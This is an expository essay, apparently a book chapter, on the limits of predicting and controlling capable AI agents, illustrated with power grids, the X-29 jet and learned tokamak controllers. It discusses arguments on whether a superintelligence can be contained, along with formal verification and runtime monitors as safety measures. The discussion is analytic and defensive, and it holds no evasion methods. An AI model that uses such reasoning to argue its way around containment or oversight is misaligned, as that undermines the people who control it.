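Some predictions take little computation because there is a shortcut. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million without a million additions. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut. The quickest way to find out what an irreducible process will do after a million steps is to carry out roughly a million steps.

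Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965, in effect, that no single method can predict what every program will have done after T steps using much less than T steps of computation. The proof resembles Turing's. If such a method existed, a program could use it to predict its own output and then do the opposite within T steps.

It is much harder to prove that a particular process has no shortcut. Wolfram's best-known candidate is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells that changes by a simple fixed rule. Its middle cell changes colour in a way that looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for a proof that finding the nth colour of that cell takes at least about n steps of work, which was still a conjecture. Matthew Cook proved that a related rule, Rule 110, can run any computer program, so the halting theorem applies to some questions about its distant future. But this shows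 only that some starting patterns are hard to predict. For weather, economies and power grids, the absence of a shortcut is at most a plausible guess.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) treats it as an established result that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of programs without running them. But it also quotes a finding by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld that weakens this claim. They took systems thought to be irreducible and built simpler ones that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without tracking the small details. So even when the only way to find a process's exact state is to run it, a forecaster may still be able to predict everything they care about with less computation.

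An agent can also forecast an irreducible system by simulating it step by step, provided it has the right rules and starting state. If its computer runs a thousand times faster than the system, the forecast will be ready in time. This fails when the system includes computers as fast as the agent's own, such as those of a rival AI trading on the electricity market.

### Why powerful predictors must be complex

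Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short, elegant program can learn to predict every reasonably simple sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. The program sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and has learned it if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it.

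For any predictor p, there is a sequence that p gets wrong at every step. A program can generate it by running p on the sequence so far and writing down the opposite of p's prediction. This program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.

Now suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn the opposite sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than n. But that complexity is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program equivalent to p, and c is the length of the extra lines. It follows that

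K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn everything up to a million bits of complexity must itself be at least about a million bits long. Legg shows that predictors of nearly this minimum length exist.

However, mathematicians cannot identify the more powerful predictors by proof. Imagine a program that searches through all proofs from a fixed set of axioms until it finds one showing that a certain predictor can learn everything up to complexity n, then prints that predictor. The program is short because it needs only the axioms and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. But the predictor it prints must have a complexity of about n. For large n, a short program would have generated something far more complex than itself, which contradicts the definition of complexity. So no such proof exists. Legg estimates that this limit applies once n is around 1,000 bits, which is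 tiny compared with modern AI models.

The sequences behind this result are very strange, so it is less alarming than it sounds for anyone who wants guarantees about AI. Legg proves that one short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate, for all n beyond some point. For the hundredth symbol, 2^n is already about 10^30, and no power grid produces data that takes so many steps to generate. The short predictor is useless in practice, however, because it runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each.

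The argument is more relevant when it takes running time into account. Legg points out that it still holds then, because writing the opposite of a prediction takes almost no computation. However much computation a predictor can use, some system that can use barely more will always do the opposite of what the predictor predicts. A highly capable agent can therefore predict many systems that do far less computation than it does, but not every system that does about as much.

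### Forecasting a system that includes the forecaster

An agent can also fail to predict a very simple system if the system reacts to the agent's forecasts. Suppose the grid agent has to announce at noon whether a backup gas plant will be running at six, and the plant's controller receives the announcement and does the opposite. This involves no chaos or difficult computation, but every forecast the agent can announce is false, even if it knows exactly how the controller works.

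Announcing probabilities doesn't help much. As Legg notes, the device can estimate which outcome the forecaster considers less likely and bring that one about. The forecaster then does no better than a coin toss.

After announcing "on", the agent knows the plant will be off, and it could still write that correct answer in a sealed note. The problem arises only when a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, which is normal for an agent running a grid. If the agent forecasts a shortage at six, it will start more plants, and the shortage won't happen. The agent has succeeded, even though its forecast was wrong. It avoids the paradox by making conditional forecasts, such as "there will be a shortage unless these plants start by five."

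Memory and time also limit what the agent can predict. A complete description of the grid would have to include the agent's own computers, and in general their memory can't hold a full copy of its own contents plus everything else. The agent also usually can't work out its future decisions ahead of time, because it would have to do the thinking that leads to them.

The agent can still predict its own behavior in outline. It may not know which reactor it will switch at 15:42, but it can have good reason to expect that it will keep the voltage within limits, just as commuters can expect to reach work without knowing where each step will land.

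### What these theorems show about AI

Yampolskiy argues that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. His proof is that a person who could predict all of the system's decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which is by definition smarter than any person. Similarly, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win, but not which moves it would choose.

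The argument is reasonable if it means that nobody can predict every decision by thinking alone, but it doesn't show that any particular decision is unpredictable. For example, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance, and that outcomes may be easier to predict than actions, but still concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow, because programmers can sometimes prove that a program will stay within limits without knowing what it will do. If a chess engine considers only legal moves, they can prove that its next move will be legal without knowing which move it will play. Likewise, engineers could limit which commands a grid agent can send without knowing which of these it will choose.

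(The argument does have a consequence for capable agents themselves. An agent that designs a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.)

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting theorem to argue that no procedure can always decide whether a program R, given the state of the world D as input, will harm humans. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first and then performs an act that harms humans. The second program does harm only if the first one halts, so a procedure that could always detect the harm could also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. They infer that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, and that the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate."

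The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that it wouldn't need to run them to solve the problems people want solved. A computer can also determine, at least in principle, whether a program will issue a certain command if the question has a deadline, such as within the next hour.

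An overseer can do without a perfect procedure by approving a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. It need never approve a harmful program, but by Rice's theorem it would reject some harmless ones, which could make it much less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal proofs work only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that these restrictions rule out the hardest problems, such as epidemics and climate change.

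The proof also treats harm as a single, clearly labelled operation in the code. In a real grid, the same command to open a breaker may be harmless one day and black out a city the next. Defining harm and modelling the grid accurately enough to detect it is probably the harder problem, and a halting checker would help with neither task. CSER agrees that programs can be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

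In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) applies similar ideas to an agent's knowledge of its own limits. The paper combines Gödel's incompleteness theorem with the prediction horizon of chaotic systems, and argues that no agent can compute how far ahead it can predict in arbitrary chaotic environments. To compute this, the agent would have to check whether its forecast stays within some tolerance for every future time and every starting state. Ganguly links this endless check to the halting problem.

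This is a proof sketch covering arbitrary environments over unlimited time, but a grid agent only needs the horizon for one grid over the next few days. Ganguly's formula gives a time by which the error must exceed the tolerance, so an agent that knew how fast errors grow could find the horizon by checking only up to that time. Finding the growth rate may be hard, and for arbitrary systems perhaps impossible. The paper's conclusion that long chains of reasoning "inevitably degrade, even for highly capable systems" goes well beyond the sketch, and Ganguly describes the link to language models as illustrative rather than empirical. Still, the paper gives an agent good reason to compare its past forecasts with what happened and not rely only on its own calculation of how good they are.

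### Building systems that people can prove safe

Even if no method can check every program, engineers can write programs that are easier to check. In *formal verification*, they write a precise specification of what a program must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. Formal verification used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change that, because the checker rejects any invalid proof a language model writes, and the model can then try again.

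Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a large project of this kind, in which Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and used Claude models to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 of the small test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses. Claude proved that each would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

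(The proofs are enormous too. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, gives the length in the title, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that Claude wrote a billion lines. They may be counting different things.)

This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because Claude needed a separate proof for each program and didn't always find one. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not verify. Sometimes Claude found bugs and had to fix them before it could complete the proof.

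The proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple family of chips, and each program does only one thing at a time. Others are already extending the approach to x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a checked proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86. Such results make it hard to argue that formal proofs will only ever apply to tiny or specialised programs.

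### What remains outside the proof

A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as scheduling half the power Spain needs. Keles therefore wants people to say which properties of which system have been proved, rather than talk about "formally verified software". Even famous verified systems, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, turned out to have bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give a recent example in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated a piece of Anthropic's software into formal mathematics and produced 16 sets of fixes. They call this excellent for finding bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models.

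Some specifications for a power grid are easy to write, such as "keep every substation below 420 kilovolts". Specifying which customers should lose power first in an emergency is much harder, because people disagree about it. Listing everything the agent must never do is harder still, so an agent could meet its whole specification and still cause a catastrophe that nobody thought to prohibit.

A proof also relies on a model of the machine that runs the program. Anthropic's proofs assume that the chip and the Linux operating system behave as modeled. kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a data compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct using Lean, another proof system. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports tests of a Lean-verified program. Across 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but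 they did find two bugs in places the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

Real chips can also differ from their models. A flaw discovered in 1994 made Intel's Pentium processor give wrong answers to certain divisions. Even in a chip with no design faults, a stray particle can flip a bit in memory. Engineers can make such failures rarer by adding spare processors and error-correcting memory, but how rare depends on the physical equipment, so it can't be established by a proof about code.

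When an agent controls a grid, the biggest gap in any proof that it will work is probably the equipment outside the computer. Suppose engineers had proved before the April 2025 blackout that a new controller would keep Spain's voltage within limits. The proof would have had to assume something about when generators disconnect, most naturally that they followed the official requirements. Many didn't, so the grid could have collapsed even though the proof was valid.

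Engineers can reduce this risk by having the system check the assumptions while it runs. If generators start disconnecting at voltages where the model keeps them connected, a monitor could hand control to a simpler and more cautious program. But the monitor can use only instrument measurements, and in a cascade as fast as the Iberian one it would have about 24 seconds to act.

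## What feedback control can and cannot do

Feedback makes wrong assumptions about a system less damaging, because a controller that keeps measuring the system can correct errors its model didn't predict. But real controllers react late, and their actuators (the devices they act through, such as valves and motors) have limited strength and speed. More intelligence helps with only some of these limits.

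### Correction in place of forecasts

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. It works without a weather forecast or a model of the house, as long as the heater can supply heat faster than the room loses it.

Balancing a stick upright on one hand is harder, because the stick is an *unstable system*: it moves away from its operating point unless something constantly corrects it. Nobody can predict which way the stick will be leaning in a minute, but the person balancing it only needs to see which way it is leaning now and move the hand that way before it leans too far. They have to predict the stick's motion just for the fraction of a second between seeing and moving.

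Very crude measurements can be enough. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give the example of a system that follows the rule

x(t+1) = 1.5 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the deviation from the target, u is the correction, and w is a disturbance of up to 0.5 in either direction. Without correction or disturbance, the deviation grows by half at every step. The controller detects only whether x is positive and pushes by 1.5 in the opposite direction. Suppose x is between 0 and 2. Then 1.5x + w is between −0.5 and 3.5, and the push brings it to between −2 and 2. The same holds for x between −2 and 0. So a deviation that starts within 2 of the target stays within 2, even though the controller never measures its size and the disturbances may follow no pattern.

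### The price of suppressing disturbances

Corrections take time to work. In a shower with a long pipe, someone who finds the water too cold turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further and then gets scalded. The bather can correct a slow drift in temperature well, but if the water swings between hot and cold in about the time it takes to travel along the pipe, each correction arrives after the swing has reversed and makes it worse.

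Engineers describe this with the *sensitivity*, |S(jω)|, the factor by which a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. A sensitivity of 0.1 means feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, and a sensitivity of 2 means feedback doubles it. S = 1/(1 + L), where L describes how a signal changes in one trip around the loop, through the controller and the system.

In 1945 the American engineer Hendrik Bode published a result about the sensitivity at all frequencies taken together. If the system is stable, whatever feedback removes at some frequencies it adds at others. If the system is unstable, feedback adds more than it removes. As a formula:

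∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ)

The left side adds up the logarithm of the sensitivity over all frequencies, measured in radians per second. On the right, each pᵢ is the growth rate of one unstable motion of the uncontrolled loop, which grows like e^(pᵢt). If the motion also oscillates, pᵢ is complex and Re takes its real part. If the uncontrolled loop is stable, it has no such motions and the total is zero. Halving the disturbances across one band of frequencies then requires doubling them across an equally wide band, or increasing them by 10% across a band about seven times as wide.

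The control engineer Gunter Stein made this integral famous among colleagues. In his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) complained that engineers had come to admire abstract mathematics more than its physical consequences. In the printed version, Stein (2003) calls the integral a conservation law and proposes the name "dirt" for the conserved quantity, because a control designer, like someone digging a ditch, can move it around but never get rid of any.

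Some theorists had replied that the law hardly matters, because a designer can spread the extra sensitivity to disturbances over infinitely many frequencies, so thinly that nobody notices. Stein answers that this would require the loop to respond very precisely over a huge range of frequencies, and physical systems don't. Above some frequency, metal parts bend, computers sample too slowly and actuators lag. Stein calls that frequency the *available bandwidth*, and practically all of the trade-off between lower sensitivity at some frequencies and higher sensitivity at others has to take place below it.

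The effect shows up in ordinary engineering. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy studied a satellite that turns by spinning a wheel, whose friction disturbs the satellite's aim. They compared controllers whose speed of response ranged from 50% to 150% of the original design's. The faster controllers suppressed slow disturbances better, but the peak sensitivity rose from 1.34 to 3.29, so the fastest more than tripled disturbances at its worst frequency. They concluded that a satellite may point most accurately with a controller much slower than the fastest that the usual safety margins allow, and used this finding to retune several NASA science satellites.

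Bode's formula covers linear systems that have one measured and one controlled quantity and whose response fades fast enough at high frequencies. Learned controllers are usually nonlinear, so the formula usually does not cover systems that use them. However, *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) extends the result to a class of nonlinear systems, and *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) derives related limits for any stabilising controller, learned or not, that uses only past and present information.

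### Short sticks and the X-29

Stein uses the stick to show how control gets harder as instability increases. In a simple model, the stick has length L and all its weight at the top. If the top is a small distance x to the side of the hand, gravity accelerates it further away at (g/L)x, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The distance x therefore grows like e^(pt), with p = √(g/L), so shorter sticks fall faster.

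A person can respond well only up to about 2 hertz, or 10 to 15 radians per second. If the controller spreads the unavoidable dirt evenly over an available bandwidth Ωₐ, Bode's integral gives a sensitivity of e^(πp/Ωₐ), and no controller with the same bandwidth can have a lower peak. With Ωₐ at 12 radians per second:

| Length of stick | Growth rate p (per second) | Time for the lean to double | Lowest possible peak sensitivity |
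|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.1 | 0.22 s | 2.3 |
| 30 cm | 5.7 | 0.12 s | 4.5 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 0.07 s | 13 |

The reciprocal of the peak sensitivity is the smallest error in the controller's model of the loop that can make the loop unstable. For the 10 cm stick, an error of less than 10% can do this. A more intelligent person would still drop the stick, but a machine with faster sensors and motors could balance it because its Ωₐ is larger.

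The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which wastes lift. But the point where lift acts moves when an aircraft passes the speed of sound, so the X-29 was much more unstable at lower speeds. Its nose could diverge at a rate of p = 6 per second, and flying it by hand would have been like balancing a foot-long stick.

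Stein works out the best that any controller could have done. The calculation uses four quantities:

- Mₛ is the peak sensitivity.
- p is the growth rate of the instability, 6 per second.
- Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the controller has to perform well, 3 radians per second.
- Ωₐ is the available bandwidth, 40 radians per second.

Suppose the sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches Mₛ at Ω₁, stays level up to Ωₐ, and is 1 from there on. Bode's integral over the rising part is Ω₁(ln Mₛ − 1), and over the level part it is (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln Mₛ. Together they have to equal πp, which gives Ωₐ ln Mₛ − Ω₁ = πp, or

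Mₛ = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ] = exp[(18.85 + 3)/40] ≈ 1.73

Military rules required a *phase margin* of 45 degrees, meaning the loop had to tolerate an extra lag of an eighth of a cycle without becoming unstable. A peak sensitivity of 1.31 or less guarantees that margin. A peak of 1.73 guarantees only about 34 degrees, and Stein's realistic version of the ideal design reached 35. By the same formula, guaranteeing 45 degrees would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, so the aircraft needed hardware roughly twice as fast.

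Several design teams used powerful software to look for a controller for the X-29 that met the rule, and none found one. They argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. The X-29 eventually flew with a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without an accident.

Grauer rechecked this analysis for NASA in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, with detailed models of the aircraft. The figure of 40 was correct, but Stein had wrongly attributed it to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers. NASA's documents put the first bending motions at about 70 radians per second, and the computers were fast enough. The limiting factor was the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second.

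In one of the models, the basic loop had an available bandwidth of about 25 radians per second. Delays in the sensor and filters cut this to about 16. The control software then raised it to about 40 by reacting to how fast the aircraft's motion was changing as well as to the motion itself. Bode's integral was 9.59 in all three versions, as the law requires, but better software increased the bandwidth over which the designers could spread the amplification of disturbances. Stein had treated that bandwidth as a fixed property of the hardware.

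A peak sensitivity of at most 1.31 is sufficient for a 45-degree phase margin, but the same data show that it isn't necessary. One of Grauer's X-29 models has a peak sensitivity of 1.8 and a phase margin of 45.0 degrees.

Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft. At worst it is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its long body starts to bend at about 33 radians per second, so it is not much easier to control. Stein's formula, with plausible values for the hardware, made the aircraft look more robust than the detailed models did. The peak sensitivities in those models looked worrying, but direct checks found acceptable margins. The project had also replaced the general military requirements with lower ones suited to the X-59's mission. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to design with. A capable agent could use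 it to learn early that a design will be difficult, but would still have to simulate the particular aircraft.

### How much information control takes

A controller also needs enough information. In Sahai and Mitter's example one bit per step was enough, because the deviation grew by a factor of only 1.5. Now suppose the deviation x doubles at every step, the disturbance w is still at most 0.5 in either direction, and the controller has to keep x between −a and a. With one bit, the controller can learn that x is, say, between 0 and a. At the next step 2x + w can be anywhere in a range of width 2a + 1. The controller's push can shift that range but can't shrink it to fit the allowed width of 2a. This is true however large a is, so the controller needs more than one bit per step.

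The *data-rate theorem* generalises this. If a deviation grows by a factor λ at each step, the controller needs at least log₂ λ bits of information per step, and in practice slightly more. If the system has several unstable motions, their requirements add up. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) reviews proofs of versions of the theorem, first for linear systems and then for many nonlinear ones. The theorem also applies to chaotic systems. The keeper who holds an insect population at a steady level, where gaps grow 1.9-fold each year, needs just under one bit a year.

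There are unusual exceptions. When deviations quadruple at each step, a controller normally needs two bits per step. But Sahai and Mitter point out that one bit is enough if the disturbance is always exactly +1 or −1. Since the controller already knows the two possible values, it only has to learn which one occurred and can calculate everything else.

The data rate the theorem requires is usually low. Stabilizing the X-29 requires less than nine bits a second, and its computers read the sensors dozens of times a second. Late information is more often the problem. Shannon capacity, the usual measure of a noisy communication link, is the rate at which bits can get through reliably if the receiver can wait long enough, but an unstable system keeps diverging during the wait. Sahai and Mitter therefore use a stricter measure, *anytime capacity*, which requires the chance of still being wrong about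 an old message to fall quickly enough as time passes.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had published a related idea, the *law of requisite variety*, in the 1950s. Suppose a control room has 3 possible responses to 12 kinds of fault, and under any one response, each fault leads to a different result. Then each result can come from at most 3 faults, one for each response, so the 12 faults must lead to at least 4 different results. To get the same result every time, the control room would need 12 responses. Measured in bits, the variety of the results is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

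Kawan and Yüksel use similar reasoning. A controller that has received n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, so it can choose among at most 2ⁿ actions. If keeping the system within bounds takes more actions than that, the controller will fail however well it chooses.

Ashby's law seriously constrains a controller when many disturbances each need a different remedy and the controller has few remedies available. It doesn't require a controller to be as complicated as the world it faces, as people sometimes assume. A thermostat with two settings can handle many kinds of weather because countless combinations of wind, sun and open windows have the same effect on the room's temperature, and any temperature between 19 and 21 degrees is acceptable. Two settings also allow many responses over time, since a sequence of ten on-or-off decisions can take 1,024 forms.

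### When the actuators run out

If actuators have limited strength, a controller can stabilize an unstable system only when the deviation is small enough. If the deviation x grows at rate p and the strongest possible correction is U, then x changes at a rate of px − U under full correction. Once x exceeds U/p, it keeps growing whatever the controller does. Doubling U doubles this limit, and doubling p halves it.

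A limit on how fast an actuator can move has a similar effect. Stein simulated an X-29 controller with such a limit and gave it increasingly large commands. It handled small commands, though it overshot each target by about 100%. Larger commands made the control surfaces move at their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge. A test pilot who gave only small commands might not have noticed the problem.

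On 2 February 1989 a prototype of Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed on landing in one of its first test flights. The pilot had only minor injuries. The Gripen was about half as unstable as the X-29. According to Stein, the cause was an unstable oscillation in which the control surfaces could not move as fast as the control software required. The engineers redesigned the control software and tested it again, and in August 1993 a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons. Another redesign succeeded, and the air force had 30 aircraft by the end of 1996. (Stein also describes the Chernobyl reactor, whose control rods went in at full speed and were still too slow.)

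The Gripen's final fix suggests that a sufficiently good controller could have avoided both crashes. The aircraft's actuators were adequate for normal flight, and the danger came from software that commanded more than they could deliver. But capable engineers who knew about this problem, and had already lost an aircraft to it, failed to prevent the second crash.

Actuators can also be unreliable. In *Control Capacity*, Ranade and Sahai (2017) study a controller whose pushes are randomly stronger or weaker than intended, independently at each step. They define *control capacity* as the greatest rate, in bits per step, at which such an actuator can remove uncertainty from a system. If deviations grow by a factor of a each step, the controller can keep them bounded only if the capacity is at least log₂ a.

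If the goal is to keep the average squared deviation bounded, Ranade and Sahai's formula for the capacity simplifies to ½ log₂(1 + μ²/σ²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the strength of a push. If deviations double at each step, the capacity must exceed one bit, so σ must be less than about 58% of μ. With a less reliable actuator, no controller succeeds, even if its sensors are perfect and it knows μ and σ exactly. A controller would do better if it could learn the strength of each push beforehand, and Ranade and Sahai calculate how much this information would help.

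### What a cleverer controller gains

A highly capable agent could solve some of these problems. The X-29 teams lost years because they did not do a short calculation, which the agent would presumably do at the start. It could also retune an overly responsive satellite and find the kind of software that raised the X-29's available bandwidth. If its model of a system were poor, it could learn a better one from data, and the smaller model error would let it safely run the system closer to the limits.

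A highly capable agent could also combine feedback with forecasting. Bode's trade-off applies to a controller that detects a disturbance only through its effects. Ranade and Sahai cite work by Nuno Martins and colleagues on how a preview of the disturbance can reduce the system's sensitivity to it. A grid agent that sees clouds approaching a solar farm can start a gas plant before the voltage or frequency changes. This works only as far ahead as the agent can forecast the clouds, and it doesn't help with a fault that comes without warning.

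Overcoming other limits requires different equipment. If the available bandwidth is too low to control the instability, engineers need faster actuators and sensors or a more stable design, such as an aircraft with a tail. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the instability's growth rate. The X-29's available bandwidth was less than seven times the growth rate.

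A limit on a controller doesn't necessarily limit a highly capable agent that can influence the system's design early enough. Such an agent might well design better actuators or refuse to build the unstable aircraft. In the Iberian blackout, an agent that took over the control room at 12:32 would have had to work with reactors that were switched by hand, but one that had advised the grid company five years earlier could have recommended automatic ones.

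### Learned controllers in fusion experiments

A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, too fast for a human to correct. Engineers normally control the plasma with hand-tuned feedback loops, but since 2022 several groups have used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and learns from a score. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists five tokamaks on which such networks have controlled the magnets.

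*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks that controlled the plasma in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Each network trained in a simulator for under 24 hours and then set the voltages of the tokamak's shaping magnets 4,000 times a second. The networks held the real plasma from the first attempt, without further tuning.

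Subbotin and colleagues tested their networks outside the training conditions. One network controlled the plasma for much longer than it had in training, with more heating. It kept the centre of the plasma in place, but the total current in the magnets was 15% too low, and the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Another network, trained with only brief bursts of heating at 2 megawatts, kept control of a plasma heated continuously at 7.5 megawatts, with larger errors that disappeared when the heating stopped. The researchers then changed how the simulator handled the plasma's pressure, and networks trained with this change kept the shape within 1.5 cm of the target even when the heating varied. So most of the extra error came from gaps in the training, and better training removed it.

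Learned controllers are becoming a regular part of tokamaks. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a system that runs learned and classical controllers side by side, and reports nine experiments with it. Earlier tools of this kind were mostly stand-alone demonstrations, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). Another DIII-D controller, described in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability*, uses a network to forecast how likely the plasma is to develop a dangerous instability, and keeps that likelihood below a threshold.

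Simulations allow harsher tests. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a network to control a simulated plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the large reactor under construction in France. The network adjusts the plasma's current, heating and height to bring its stored energy and *safety factor* to target values. The safety factor describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the doughnut-shaped plasma, and it affects stability. The network brought both quantities within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 cases. In most of the others, the current and heating both ended at their upper limits, so the network had little left to adjust.

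Choi and colleagues then changed the physics of the simulated plasma, including how heat escapes and how much of the heating the plasma absorbs, without retraining the controller. The typical error rose from about 3% to between 4% and 5%, and was about 5% for targets outside the training range. That is much better than a controller could do by memorising the right settings for each target. But all the simulations shared the same basic equations, and the researchers chose only targets that the altered plasmas could reach.

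Adishchev and colleagues gave their controller a harder task. It had to enlarge a small simulated plasma that leans on the wall, detach it and hold it away from the wall until 1.2 seconds had passed. In 1,024 varied tests, it detached the plasma 86% of the time and held it to the end 58% of the time. Failures were concentrated at high currents. The controller held the plasma to the end in 73% of cases with target currents of 200 to 250 kiloamperes, but in only 28% with targets of 300 to 350 kiloamperes. Adishchev and colleagues believe that many of the high-current targets are impossible for any controller to reach without extra heating. The tests alone can't show which targets were impossible and which the network never learned to reach, but an operator can use them to see where this controller is unreliable.

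Choi and colleagues also tested their network with a faulty sensor. They set a target of 270 megajoules of stored energy and, halfway through, added 50 megajoules to the reading. The network cut the heating until the reading was back near 270, which left the true energy at about 223. When they subtracted 50 megajoules instead, the true energy rose to about 318. Choi and colleagues count these runs as successes because the test was meant to show that the network responds to measurements, which it does. But the true energy was 17% off target while the reading showed it on target, which is a bad result for anyone who needs the true value.

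A better controller of the same kind would make the same mistake, because only one of the seven numbers it receives measures the energy. Revealing the fault would take a second sensor or a model of how much energy a given amount of heating should produce. Even the model might not be enough to identify the fault, because in a real tokamak that relationship changes with the plasma's density, its impurities and the coating on the walls. A surprising reading could therefore mean either that the sensor has failed or that the plasma has changed.

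## Showing that a system almost never fails

The tokamak researchers tested their controllers in a hundred or a thousand simulated runs, enough to measure failure rates of 15% or 42%. A country that lets an agent control its power grid needs disasters to be far rarer than that. It takes a long time to measure how often rare failures happen, so an agent could be extremely reliable without anyone being able to show it.

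### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with the same small probability p, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n clean trials, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

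p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than 1% of the time. If one of the n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

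If the target is one failure per billion hours and each hour counts as one trial, the rule calls for three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running together. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that targets like this for safety-critical systems prompted their work on the subject around 1990.

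The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. If the developers change the software after year 20, strictly speaking they have to start counting again.

A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely is no more encouraging. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another year, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a thousand more years.

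### Attempts to shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA, sets an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 units would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Butler and Finelli then look for quicker methods.

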